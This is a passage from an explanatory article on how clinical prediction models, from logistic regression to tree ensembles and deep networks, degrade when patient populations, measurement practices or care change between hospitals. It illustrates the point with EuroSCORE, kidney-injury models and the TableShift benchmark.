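Van Amsterdam tested his rule on a published registry of cardiovascular models, using 1,170 external validations of 342 models for which both the original and the validation AUROC were reported. For each validation, he divided the change in AUROC by the original AUROC's distance from 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a loss of one fifth. If diagnostic models predict from effects and prognostic models from causes, this change should vary less among the diagnostic models. As expected, the variance was 8.2 times as large among the prognostic models, with a confidence interval from 3.4 to 15.1.

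This evidence is weaker than the total of 1,170 validations suggests, because only 16 of them, covering 11 models, tested diagnostic models. The variance also includes chance error, so if those 16 studies were larger than the rest, their results would vary less regardless of the direction of causation. Many of the validations test the same model, so they are not fully independent. The registry also had no usable measurements of calibration, so half of the rule remains untested. Van Amsterdam says it may be too crude to assume that diagnostic models predict from effects and prognostic models from causes, since many diagnostic models also use age or other risk factors that precede the disease.

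Van Calster and colleagues describe a clear exception, a comparison of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. If only prevalence had differed, each model's c-statistic would have been about the same in both settings, but every model's was higher at the cancer centres (0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.93). Perhaps the cancers there were more advanced and easier to recognise. Epidemiologists call this a *spectrum effect*, and it means that P(X|Y) changed along with P(Y).

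EuroSCORE is a prognostic model, so under the rule, its calibration should have stayed stable, but it got worse. The same happened to several models that predict hospital-acquired kidney injury. Researchers built them on 2003 records from US veterans' hospitals and tracked their performance to 2012. The models increasingly overestimated the risk, while their c-statistics stayed around 0.75.

The theorem covers only changes of case-mix, so these cases don't refute it but indicate that something else changed as well. In heart surgery, that was probably better care, a form of concept shift. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) similarly points to different standards of care and unrecorded prognostic factors to explain why the calibration of prognostic models varied between groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues consider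 calibration the more fragile property in practice, which would make sense if treatment and record-keeping usually change along with the case-mix.

I think the rule is therefore more useful for interpreting a result than for predicting one. If a prognostic model ranks patients less well at a new hospital but its predicted risks are still right, the patients there may simply be more alike, and refitting the model may not help. If its predicted risks are wrong, the cause should be investigated. For a diagnostic model, one should expect wrong risks, and van Amsterdam concludes that such a model probably needs recalibration in every new setting. He adds that when both the ranking and the accuracy of the risks stay stable, the most likely reason is that the two places hardly differed, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would perform after a real change.

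### How much of a drop comes from the patients?

Researchers can estimate how far a lower c-statistic reflects a narrower range of patients. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a method that applies the model to each patient at the new site and treats the predicted risk as correct. It then simulates an outcome for each patient with that probability, so that someone with a 10% risk has the event in about one simulation in ten. The c-statistic on these simulated outcomes, averaged over at least 100 repetitions, is the *model-based c-statistic*. It is the c-statistic the model would be expected to get at this site if its predicted risks were correct for every patient. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren,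 Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that needs no simulation. Neither method uses the patients' real outcomes.

The first large-scale application was to the 104 cardiovascular models from the previous section, whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on clinical-trial data. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, tested them in 158 pairings of a model with a trial and found a median model-based c-statistic of 0.68. Case-mix therefore accounts for the drop from 0.76 to 0.68, and the remaining drop to 0.64 is due to the models being wrong about the trial patients.

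Accounts of this result differ on how much of the loss is due to case-mix. Subtracting the medians gives two thirds, Gulati and colleagues report about half, and Van Calster and colleagues say one third. The one-third figure seems to come from reading the two steps in reverse. The gap between the first two figures is easier to explain, because subtracting medians of different quantities need not give exact shares, and only 111 of the 158 pairings had an original c-statistic.

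The share of the loss due to case-mix also varied by disease. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina), the c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the model-based value was 0.71, so nearly all of the loss came from case-mix. But case-mix cannot explain the models' poor calibration. The median calibration slope was 0.64, and the typical gap between predicted and observed risk was about half the outcome rate. Overfitting could explain part of this, and so could changes in treatment, since many of the trials were run when older treatments were in use.

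A c-statistic that doesn't fall can be misleading too. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the patients at the second site varied more, which should have raised the c-statistic from 0.92 to 0.96. But the model's one input was a weaker predictor there, which cancelled the gain and left the c-statistic at 0.92. The same researchers tested a model of death after brain injury, with a c-statistic of 0.71, on 14 other studies. It scored 0.68 in one and 0.69 in another. In the first study, the model-based value, which is the c-statistic expected for those patients if the model still held, was 0.69, so the difference in patients explains the fall. In the second it was 0.77, so the model did much worse than it should have.

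In the simulation, no formula could have closed the remaining gap, because with a single input there is only one sensible way to rank the patients. Gulati and colleagues call such a gap "model invalidity", which can suggest that a better formula would close it. Nieboer and colleagues therefore also refit the model on the new patients, which gives the best ranking of those patients that the same inputs can support.

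In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) measure how closely each outside patient resembles the development data. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it, trained only on the development patients. A large reconstruction error suggests that a patient is unlike those in the development data. They can then test the model separately on similar and dissimilar patients, or give more weight to the similar ones.

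They applied this method to predictions of death after catheter-based heart valve replacement, using the Dutch heart registry. In some settings, the model performed poorly overall but did as well for some groups of patients as it had in internal validation. In others, it performed acceptably overall but had a serious weakness in one group. The method needs some overlap between the two populations and can match patients only on recorded characteristics. If the model still fails on patients like those in its training data, the cause could be overfitting or concept shift, and the comparison doesn't show which.

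### Dividing the blame among several changes

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) divide a drop in performance among any number of simultaneous changes. They use a causal diagram of the variables to split the data into parts, such as the distribution of age and the distribution of vital signs at a given age. They then estimate how the model would perform at a hospital where only some of these parts had changed. Since no such hospital exists, they imitate one by reweighting the training hospital's patients.

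The effect of one change can depend on which others have already happened. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, which averages a change's effect over every order in which the changes could occur. Suppose a new P(X) alone raises a model's error by 2 points, a new P(Y|X) alone raises it by 4, and both together raise it by 10. P(X) adds 2 points if it changes first and 6 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 4. The share of P(Y|X) is the average of 4 and 8, which is 6. The shares always add up to the total increase in error, and a change that helps the model gets a negative share.

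In one test, researchers trained a model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest to predict death in intensive care, then applied it in the South. They had removed many of the older patients from the training data, so they knew that age should account for some of the rise in error. Their method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the loss by 36.6%. This is encouraging, though the researchers had created the problem themselves.

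The method assumes that the causal diagram is correct, that the data include every variable in it, that its parts change independently, and that everything occurring at the new hospital also occurs at the old one. The first assumption is especially hard to check because, in general, observational data alone cannot show which of two variables causes the other. Zhang and colleagues give two invented datasets, one in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X, where a model's error rises by the same amount. The change in X causes the rise in the first dataset, and the change in Y causes it in the second.

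Zhang and colleagues applied their method to tumour detection in images of tissue slides from five hospitals. It attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images, P(X), and little to changes in P(Y|X). They had assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists assign the label by looking at the image. But if Y means the tumour itself, then Y causes the image, since a tumour changes how tissue looks. The same loss would then have to be divided between changes in how common tumours are and changes in how they look on each hospital's slides.

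## How do regression models go wrong when the data change?

Logistic regression is the easiest kind of model in which to trace a change in the data through to a wrong prediction, because each prediction comes from one line of arithmetic. For a patient with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the predicted risk p satisfies

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. The right side contains the *intercept*, b₀, and the *coefficients*, b₁, b₂ and so on. Raising x₁ by one unit adds b₁ to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁, whatever the patient's other values are. Linear regression, which predicts a quantity such as length of stay, uses the same sum without the logarithm and has most of the same weaknesses.

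### Inputs measured differently

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model has a coefficient of 1.2 per mg/dL of creatinine, and a new hospital's assay reads 0.2 mg/dL too high. The model then adds 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 to every patient's log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.27. For a patient whose predicted risk should be 10%, the model predicts about 12.4%.

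An error that affects all patients alike doesn't change their ranking, but if the hospital has two laboratories and only one uses the new assay, the ranking will be wrong too. A patient with a 10% risk whose blood was tested with the new assay will score above a patient with a 12% risk whose blood was tested with the old one.

An assay that reads 10% too high causes a different error, making the predictions too extreme because the sickest patients' risks rise the most. For a patient with a creatinine of 1 mg/dL, it adds 0.12 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.13. For a patient with a creatinine of 4 mg/dL, it adds 0.48, which multiplies the odds by 1.62.

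Clinicians' habits can matter as much as equipment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, each examined by one of 40 clinicians. About 20% of the variation in recorded use of hormonal therapy came from differences between the clinicians. Some recorded it in almost none of their patients and others in about 20%. When surveyed, clinicians with high rates turned out to have asked about it more thoroughly, and the 40 clinicians disagreed on what counted as hormonal therapy.

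Van Calster and colleagues warn that measuring a predictor more carefully can make a model perform worse. One reason is that random error in the training data affects the coefficients the model learns. Suppose the log odds of a stroke rise by 0.04 for each mmHg of a patient's usual blood pressure, but the training clinic took one hurried reading per patient, and a quarter of the variation between readings was noise. A patient whose reading was 30 mmHg above average would typically have a usual pressure only about 22.5 mmHg above average, because high readings are partly due to random error. The model therefore learns a coefficient of about 0.03, which is right for hurried readings but too small for readings closer to patients' usual pressure.

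A second clinic removes the noise by averaging many readings, so a patient who measures 30 mmHg above average there has a true pressure 30 mmHg above average. If the risk at average pressure is 10%, this patient's risk is 27%, but the model predicts 21%. It also overestimates the risk for patients with low pressure. In this example, the more accurate readings improve the model's ranking of patients but worsen its calibration. Van Calster and colleagues add that installing a model may lead staff to measure its inputs more carefully, which can distort its predictions in the same way.

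### A straight line beyond the data

Logistic regression assumes that each input has a straight-line effect on the log odds, and it extends that line to values no training patient had. Suppose all the training patients had a blood potassium between 4 and 6 mmol/L, where the risk of death rises with potassium, and the coefficient is 1.0 per mmol/L. If the model predicts a 5% risk for a patient at 4 mmol/L, it predicts 1.2% for an otherwise similar patient at 2.5 mmol/L. That prediction may be too low, because very low potassium can also stop the heart, but the output doesn't show that the patient's potassium was outside the training range.

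A straight line can also be wrong inside the observed range. If the true relation is curved, the line is a compromise fitted to the training hospital's mix of patients. A clinic whose patients are mostly at one end of the range will get larger errors, even if P(Y|X) is the same in both places.

The first version of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, added risks together when it should have multiplied odds. Each risk factor contributed a fixed number of points to this additive score. Suppose a patient starts with a 2% risk of dying, and two risk factors each triple the odds. Either one alone raises the risk to 5.8%. For a patient with both, adding the two increases gives 9.5%, but multiplying the odds gives 15.5%. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 review, the additive score tended to underestimate the risk of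 high-risk patients, and a logistic version followed in 2003 to address this.

### An intercept from another decade

Ordinary fitting sets the intercept so that the average predicted risk equals the share of training patients who had the event. The intercept therefore includes the effect of anything that affected all those patients alike, such as the quality of anaesthesia at the time. If later improvements halve every patient's odds of dying, the intercept should fall by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), but it stays the same in the existing model.

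Falling baseline risk seems to explain most of the logistic EuroSCORE's failure in Britain, where it overestimated deaths by a growing margin across 317,292 operations. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012) found in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* that the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37 in ten years. The patients' average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2, and the share having only a coronary bypass fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. Both changes would tend to raise the model's predictions, but actual deaths fell. A patient at the end of the decade was about half as likely to die as one with the same recorded risk factors at the start. Hickey and colleagues conclude that the model's calibration worsened in large part because it did not adjust for this fall in baseline risk.

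EuroSCORE II, published in 2012, used newer data from 22,381 patients at 154 hospitals in 43 countries. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) checked it in every quarter from 2013 to 2019 on 103,404 Dutch operations. The c-statistic stayed between 0.82 and 0.89, so the model ranked patients well, and the calibration slope stayed close to 1, so it spread their risks by about the right amount. But it predicted too many deaths overall, with a ratio of observed to expected deaths between 0.50 and 0.95. In the worst quarter, correcting this would have meant lowering the intercept by 0.81, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by 0.44.

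The overestimation in the Dutch data did not grow much over the seven years, so it isn't really a case of drift. Dutch patients died less often than the model's development patients (2.8% against 3.9%), even though 44% of their operations were urgent or emergency procedures, compared with 23% in the development data. The figures depend partly on estimates, because 36% of the patients lacked at least one value and the researchers filled the gaps statistically. Some gaps arose because clinicians may not assign a heart failure class, which the model requires, to patients who aren't short of breath.

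### Coefficients that stand for something else

Fitter patients, as well as better care, may explain why the EuroSCORE models overestimated risk. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a study of a complete national series over 15 years, found that the hospital death rate among patients in their eighties halved to 4.4%, while their average logistic EuroSCORE stayed high. The study attributes the fall to better anaesthesia and better care around the operation, but also suggests that patients may have become fitter for their age. EuroSCORE records age but not fitness for one's age, so its coefficient for age reflects the average fitness of the older patients in its training data.

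Any regression coefficient averages over differences between patients that the inputs don't record. Suppose a model records diabetes only as yes or no. At the training hospital, half of the diabetic patients have kidney damage and a 20% risk of some complication, and the other half have a 5% risk, so the model learns a risk of 12.5% for every diabetic patient. In a general practice where only one diabetic patient in ten has kidney damage, the correct average is 6.5%. Diabetes and kidney damage are as harmful as before, but the risk given the recorded inputs has changed. If smokers without diabetes have a 10% risk in both places, the model will also wrongly rank diabetic patients at the practice as higher risk than those smokers.

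Unrecorded differences between patients can distort a coefficient even when they are unrelated to the input. Suppose a finding triples every patient's odds of dying. Half of the patients are robust, with odds of 0.05 without the finding, and half are frail, with odds of 1. The average risk is 27% without the finding and 44% with it. Converted to odds, that is only a 2.1-fold increase, so a model with no input for frailty learns a multiplier of 2.1. In a nursing home where everyone is frail, the correct multiplier is 3.

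Other coefficients depend on how selectively doctors order tests. Suppose a model triples the predicted odds of sepsis for any patient whose doctor orders a blood culture. If another hospital takes cultures from everyone with a fever, a feverish patient with a 5% risk will get a prediction of about 14%. A patient who has sepsis without a fever gets no such increase and may rank below many healthier patients.

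The coefficient for a treatment can have the wrong sign. If doctors give a protective drug only to the sickest patients, those who receive it may still die more often than those who don't, so the model associates the drug with higher risk. When a new guideline extends the drug to milder cases, the model will predict a higher risk for these patients because they take the drug, even though the drug lowers their risk.

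Some scores explicitly include a doctor's judgement. In the Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, one item is whether the doctor thinks another diagnosis is less likely than an embolism. Van Calster and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.50 for this item. Kappa measures agreement between observers and is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two doctors in the same emergency department can therefore give the same patient different scores.

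Changes in how staff work and record data may matter more than changes in the patients. In *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems in use, calibration got worse mainly where more inputs were missing, data arrived later or some inputs became unavailable. Changes in demographics and in the frequency of the outcome were more weakly associated with worse calibration. These are correlations across systems, and some other change that accompanied the missing data could have caused the decline, but they are consistent with coefficients that depend on a hospital's routines.

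### Nine years of kidney injuries

The kidney-injury models from US veterans' hospitals, whose ranking of patients held up while their predicted risks did not, also show how different kinds of model perform as they age. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) describes seven models fitted to the same admissions: several kinds of regression, a neural network, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

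All seven models overestimated the risk, but the error grew over time only in the regressions and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. The rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the overestimation closely followed this fall. If nothing else had changed, a model that kept its 2003 intercept would have ended up with odds about 1.26 times too high, nearly the same error as in the creatinine example. The falling rate doesn't explain why the models diverged. The divergence coincided with changes in how strongly individual inputs were associated with kidney injury, which would make fixed coefficients out of date.

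A regression model can drift about as little as a machine-learning model. The thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven models of death within 30 days of admission, and one of the regressions, a ridge regression, drifted about as little as the random forest. Ridge regression shrinks its coefficients, which makes its predictions respond less when the mix of patients changes. Davis still concludes that regressions need more frequent checks and updates than the machine-learning models.

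Later studies show the same problem in newer data. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models"* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) discusses models fitted to British heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested on those from 2017 to 2019. Performance declined for all of them, including a new logistic regression, and for EuroSCORE II. The main measure combines ranking, calibration and clinical usefulness in one number, so it doesn't show which of these got worse, and a reviewer objected to it for that reason.

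*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, published in 2025, followed a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify high-risk patients. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of risk, the share of all individuals whom the score correctly flagged fell from 1.8% to 1.4%. That share would also fall if the outcome became rarer, so the drop alone doesn't show that the score got worse at ranking patients by risk.

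### What simplicity buys

A slightly different input to a logistic regression always produces a slightly different prediction, and the resulting error is easy to estimate in advance. A hospital that knows its assay reads 0.2 mg/dL too high can multiply that by the assay's coefficient to find the effect on the predicted log-odds, then subtract it. When only the overall level of predicted risk is wrong, as with EuroSCORE II in the Netherlands, changing the intercept corrects every patient's risk.

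That correction needs to be local. Van Dijk and colleagues mention an earlier study at a single Dutch centre where EuroSCORE II underestimated deaths. Lowering the intercept to suit the national average would have made that centre's predictions worse.

Changing the intercept cannot correct a model's other coefficients. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2026) describes a refitted version that had better calibration and discrimination than the original in 16,374 Swedish operations. A new intercept alone could not have improved the discrimination. However, the original was at a disadvantage because it predicts death in hospital, while the refitted version predicts death within 120 days.

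A regression model with few inputs and a visible formula can still make large errors. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) lists a penalised logistic regression for emergency visits in Colombia that had a calibration slope of 12.23 on outside patients, which means that real differences in log odds between patients were about twelve times as large as the model predicted. The formula also doesn't show what its coefficients stand for. A coefficient of 1.1 for a blood culture order looks the same whether doctors order cultures for a few patients or for everyone with a fever.

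Even a simple correction can be delayed for years. The first EuroSCORE came out in 1999, and its developers did not recalibrate it until 2010. By then it was predicting more than twice as many deaths in Britain as occurred. The EuroSCORE website now says the second version also needs recalibration, and invites surgeons to contribute data for a third.

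## How do decision trees and their ensembles go wrong?

Unlike a logistic regression, a decision tree usually gives the same prediction when an input changes slightly, but occasionally gives a very different one.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient, such as whether the blood lactate is above 2.0 mmol/L. (Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen.) The answers lead to a *leaf*, and the predicted risk is the share of training patients in that leaf who had the event.

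To build a tree, the computer tries every input and every threshold and keeps the split that makes outcomes within the two groups most uniform. A common measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group with the event. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome. Suppose 96 of 1,000 training patients have sepsis, so the impurity is 0.174. Splitting at a lactate of 2.0 produces 600 patients with a 4% risk and 400 with an 18% risk, and the average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 0.164. If no other split gives a lower average, the tree uses this one, and the computer then looks for the best split within each group. The computer never checks whether a different first split would have led to a better tree. Checking every possible tree is rarely practical. Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference*,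 count about 56 trillion trees of up to four levels with only ten yes-or-no inputs.

Developers usually combine many trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the training patients and may use only a random selection of inputs at each split. The forest then averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting, the method behind version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, adds a fraction of each new tree's correction to a running total, usually of log odds. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for gradient boosting.

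### Jumps at a threshold

In the tree above, a patient with a lactate of 1.95 has a predicted risk of 4%. If the machine reads 0.1 too high, the result is 2.05 and the predicted risk rises to 18%. For a patient at 1.5, the same error leaves the predicted risk at 4%.

Averaging many trees makes the jump smaller. Suppose the thresholds in a forest are spread evenly from 1.8 to 2.2, with the same two risks on either side. At 1.95, three eighths of the trees put the patient on the high-risk side, and the average risk is 9.25%. At 2.05, five eighths do, and the average rises to 12.75%. The same error now moves the risk by 3.5 percentage points. But a hospital alert set at 10% is itself a threshold, so the error still triggers it.

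The thresholds may also be less spread out than this. If doctors at the training hospital start treatment whenever lactate exceeds 2.0, outcomes may actually change at that value, and most trees will split close to it. In a boosted model, their steps add up. If 33 small trees split at 2.0 and each adds 0.05 to the log odds above it, the total of 1.65 raises a 4% risk to about 18%, just as the single tree does.

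### Flat predictions outside the training range

If a tree's highest lactate threshold is 4.0, otherwise identical patients at 4.1 and 15 get the same prediction. Forests and boosted trees have the same limit, since each tree's predictions stop changing beyond its last threshold. In the potassium example from the previous section, the regression extended its line and predicted a 1.2% risk for a patient far below the training range. A tree would give that patient about the same 5% as patients at the bottom of the range. If very low potassium is dangerous, 5% is closer to the true risk but still too low, and the output looks normal.

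An extreme input can produce an ordinary-looking prediction, for example when the units change. A lactate of 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. If a new hospital sends its results in mg/dL, nearly every patient's value is above the tree's threshold of 2.0, so the tree predicts a risk of 18% for all of them. A regression would probably predict risks close to 100% for many of these patients, which staff would notice sooner.

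*More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) illustrates the problem with invented data in which a trend continues past the training range. A decision tree fits the training points better than a straight line, but does far worse on points beyond that range. If the trend had levelled off, the tree would have done better than the line. Bondarenko also won a weather-forecasting contest in which the training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates and the test data added snowy and polar ones. His neural networks had an error score of 1.14, compared with 1.34 for the organisers' boosted trees. But the test also included familiar climates, and the organisers' entry came 55th of 73, so better tuning may explain some of the difference.

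### Splits on whether someone ordered a test

A tree can split on whether a result exists. XGBoost, for example, learns at each split which way to send patients whose value is missing. Suppose the training hospital measures lactate only when a doctor is worried, and patients without a result have a 1% risk of sepsis. Patients with a result below 2.0 have a 4% risk, because the doctor already suspected an infection.

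A second hospital measures lactate in everyone. Of every 1,000 patients there, 700 would have gone untested at the first hospital, and 7 of these 700 have sepsis. If all 700 have lactate below 2.0, the tree gives each of them a 4% risk and so predicts 28 cases instead of 7. The tree can also underestimate risk, which is more dangerous. If a slow laboratory system hasn't yet returned a septic patient's result, the tree gives that patient a 1% risk.

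A decision tree can split patients by whether a test is missing, and the two branches below that split can use entirely different inputs and thresholds. A change in testing habits can therefore send patients down a branch that the tree learned from a different kind of patient. In a logistic regression, by contrast, an indicator for a missing test only adds a fixed amount to the log odds.

### Leaves with few patients

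Each level of a tree divides the patients again. If 20,000 training patients split evenly ten times, about 20 remain in each leaf. If the true risk in a leaf is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of its patients had the event, and the leaf's predicted risk is then zero.

An internal test can reveal this kind of overfitting when it affects many patients, but not when few patients fall in the leaf. Suppose only eight training patients were over 85 and on dialysis, and none of them died. If their true risk was 20%, this would happen by chance about one time in six. The internal test would contain perhaps two such patients, too few to show that the leaf's prediction of no deaths is wrong. At a hospital with a large dialysis unit, hundreds of patients could fall in that leaf. Developers can require a minimum number of patients per leaf, and forests average over many versions of the tree, but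 neither adds information about patients who are rare in the training data.

### Does any kind of model hold up better?

Davis's finding that random forests drifted less than most regressions came from one health system and two outcomes. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) made a much broader comparison in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, testing 19 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks and training methods meant to improve robustness, on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. For each task, they trained on one group of people and measured accuracy on held-out members of that group and on a different group.

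Seven of the tasks are medical. The losses below are those of tuned boosted trees, in percentage points.

| Task | Training group | New group | Outcome frequency | Rise in frequency | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Other insurance | Medicare or Medicaid | 8.5% → 12.4% | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within 6 hours | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | Longer stays | 1.2% → 7.5% | 6.3 | 6.1 |
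| Readmission of diabetic patients | Other admission routes | Emergency room | 41.6% → 49.4% | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| High blood lead in children | Higher-income families | Low-income families | 2.9% → 8.0% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | White non-Hispanic people | Other groups | 12.7% → 17.4% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| High blood pressure | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 40.2% → 58.4% | 18.2 | 4.4 |
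| Intensive care for over 3 days | Other insurance | Medicare | 39.8% → 45.6% | 5.8 | 3.4 |

If a program always answered "no", its accuracy would fall by exactly as many percentage points as the outcome's frequency rose. For sepsis, it would score 98.8% on the training group and 92.5% on the new one, and almost every method in the benchmark got these same two scores. Almost every method also matched a constant "no" on the lead task. The losses on these two tasks therefore reflect the outcome becoming more common, and are almost no evidence of whether the models can still detect it. On both intensive-care tasks, the boosted trees did better than a constant "no", while most of the neural networks did not. CatBoost correctly predicted the length of stay for 67% of the new group, compared with 54% for a plain neural network.

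Across all methods and tasks, accuracy on the training group and the change in outcome frequency together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the new group. Most of that variance lies between tasks, since nearly any method predicts unemployment with about 96% accuracy and readmission with about 60%. A formula can therefore fit the data very well without predicting which method will transfer best on a given task. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between loss of accuracy and their measure of concept shift. That measure compares a neural network's internal activations in the two groups without using the new group's outcomes, so it cannot directly detect a change in P(Y|X).

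No method consistently beat the boosted trees. CatBoost did best overall, averaging 99.4% of the highest accuracy that any method achieved on the new group. XGBoost and LightGBM reached 96.4%, barely ahead of the plain neural network at 96.1%. More than half of CatBoost's lead over the other two tree programs comes from a single task about home loans, so this is weak evidence for tree models in general.

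Gardner and colleagues also conclude that robust training and domain generalisation methods narrow the gap between groups, but only by lowering accuracy on the training group. Even the narrowing is doubtful, because the average for ordinary methods includes a school task where they lost about 35 points, and the researchers did not run the domain generalisation methods on that task. On the nine tasks where they ran all the methods, CatBoost lost 3.5 points on average and the plain neural network 4.0, while the six domain generalisation methods lost between 4.6 and 6.6.

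The tasks also aren't a random sample of real changes, because Gardner and colleagues included only those where tuned boosted trees lost accuracy. When there was no obvious way to divide the data, they tried several and kept the one with the largest loss for those trees, which puts trees at a disadvantage in the comparison. They first split the sepsis data by hospital and found no gap in accuracy, so they split it by length of stay instead. The lack of a gap between hospitals isn't very reassuring, because accuracy barely depends on a model's skill when so few patients have sepsis. None of the 19 methods is a logistic regression or a foundation model, so the benchmark can't show whether either holds up better than trees.

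*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022), an earlier comparison by the same researchers, did include logistic regression. It tested 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, including a diabetes survey, and measured each model's accuracy in the group where it did worst. Most of these groups were combinations of race and sex. Tree ensembles matched or beat neural networks that were specially trained to protect the worst group, and they needed less tuning. But all the groups were present in the training data, so the test was easier than moving a model to a new hospital.

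### Trees and regression on calibration

Accuracy doesn't show whether predicted risks are correct. Alabi and colleagues collect comparisons of calibration slopes, which are ideally 1, and the results conflict. In Iwagami and colleagues' study of readmissions at 38 Japanese hospitals, logistic regression kept a slope of about 1 on later patients, while forests and boosted trees had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. For deaths among dialysis patients, Peng and colleagues found a slope of 1.57 for regression and 1.15 for boosted trees. In the Colombian study where a penalised regression had a slope of 12.23, boosted trees had a slope of 1.2.

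Tree ensembles also differ from one another in calibration. Lynam and colleagues compared models that distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes in 1,464 young adults, and found calibration slopes of 0.98 for gradient boosting and 1.41 for a random forest. A slope of 1.41 means the forest's predicted risks were too close together. Averaging can cause this, because a forest predicts a risk near 0% or 100% only if nearly all of its trees agree. Alabi and colleagues interpret the forest's slope as overfitting, but overfitting normally gives a slope below 1. Because results vary this much, a hospital has little reason to expect a model to be well calibrated just because of its type.

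### Trees trained for the worst case

Ordinary training assumes that the recorded values are correct. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, look for the tree that does best after the most damaging changes to those values, within a limit. If xᵢ is a patient's record, ξᵢ a change to it and yᵢ the true outcome, they choose the tree π that solves

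max over trees π of [ min over permitted changes ξ of (the number of patients with π(xᵢ + ξᵢ) = yᵢ) ]

The limit applies to the total across all changes. If an input has probability ρ of staying the same, changing it by one unit adds ln[1 / (1 − ρ)] to that total, which is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.92 for ρ = 0.6. In one tested setting, the limit for 100 patients is about 16.3, enough to change seven values with ρ = 0.9 by one unit each, or 17 values with ρ = 0.6.

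For each candidate tree, the computer finds the smallest change that would make the tree misclassify each patient it had classified correctly. It applies these changes, smallest first, until the next one would exceed a limit on total change. It then looks for a tree that performs better under those changes, and repeats the process until it finds no improvement. The final tree tends to avoid thresholds close to many patients' values, especially for unreliable inputs.

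Justin and colleagues tested these trees on 12 public datasets, making 5,000 randomly altered copies of the test data for each setting. The robust trees improved accuracy over ordinary optimal trees by up to 12.48% on the worst copy and up to 4.85% on average. The gains were similar when the alterations were somewhat larger or smaller than those assumed during training.

The robust trees were 5 to 10 points less accurate on unaltered data at the settings that worked best under shift. On TableShift's medical tasks, boosted trees lost only 3 to 6 points when moved to the new group. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a hospital could easily lose more accuracy by using robust trees than it would have lost from the shift. The robust trees were also smaller. The median number of splits fell from four with the smallest budgets to two or three at the better settings, and to zero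 with the largest budget, where the typical tree predicts the same outcome for every patient.

The simulated changes moved each value up or down independently, whereas a new assay shifts all patients' results in the same direction. Justin and colleagues also compared single trees only with other single trees, so a random forest might provide much of the same protection without special training. The search is also slow. With the largest budget, 72 of 192 runs reached the two-hour limit before the computer could show that its tree was close to the best possible. The largest of the 12 datasets had 3,196 records, far fewer than a hospital collects in a year.

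## Why do deep networks learn to recognise the hospital as well as the disease?

A deep network for X-rays starts from the brightness of each pixel and has to build its own features, whereas a regression or a decision tree starts from features that people have already named, such as age or lactate. In the usual type for images, the *convolutional neural network*, the first layer passes small filters across the picture. Each filter calculates a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, so one filter may give high values at vertical edges and another at bright dots. The next layer applies filters to those results. After many layers, the values can correspond to a rib, a shadow or a printed letter. The last layer is essentially a logistic regression on these features.

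Ordinary training adjusts the weights in every layer of a deep network to reduce its error. Nobody chooses the features, so the network learns to use any pattern that helps, whether it is in the lung or in the corner of the X-ray film.

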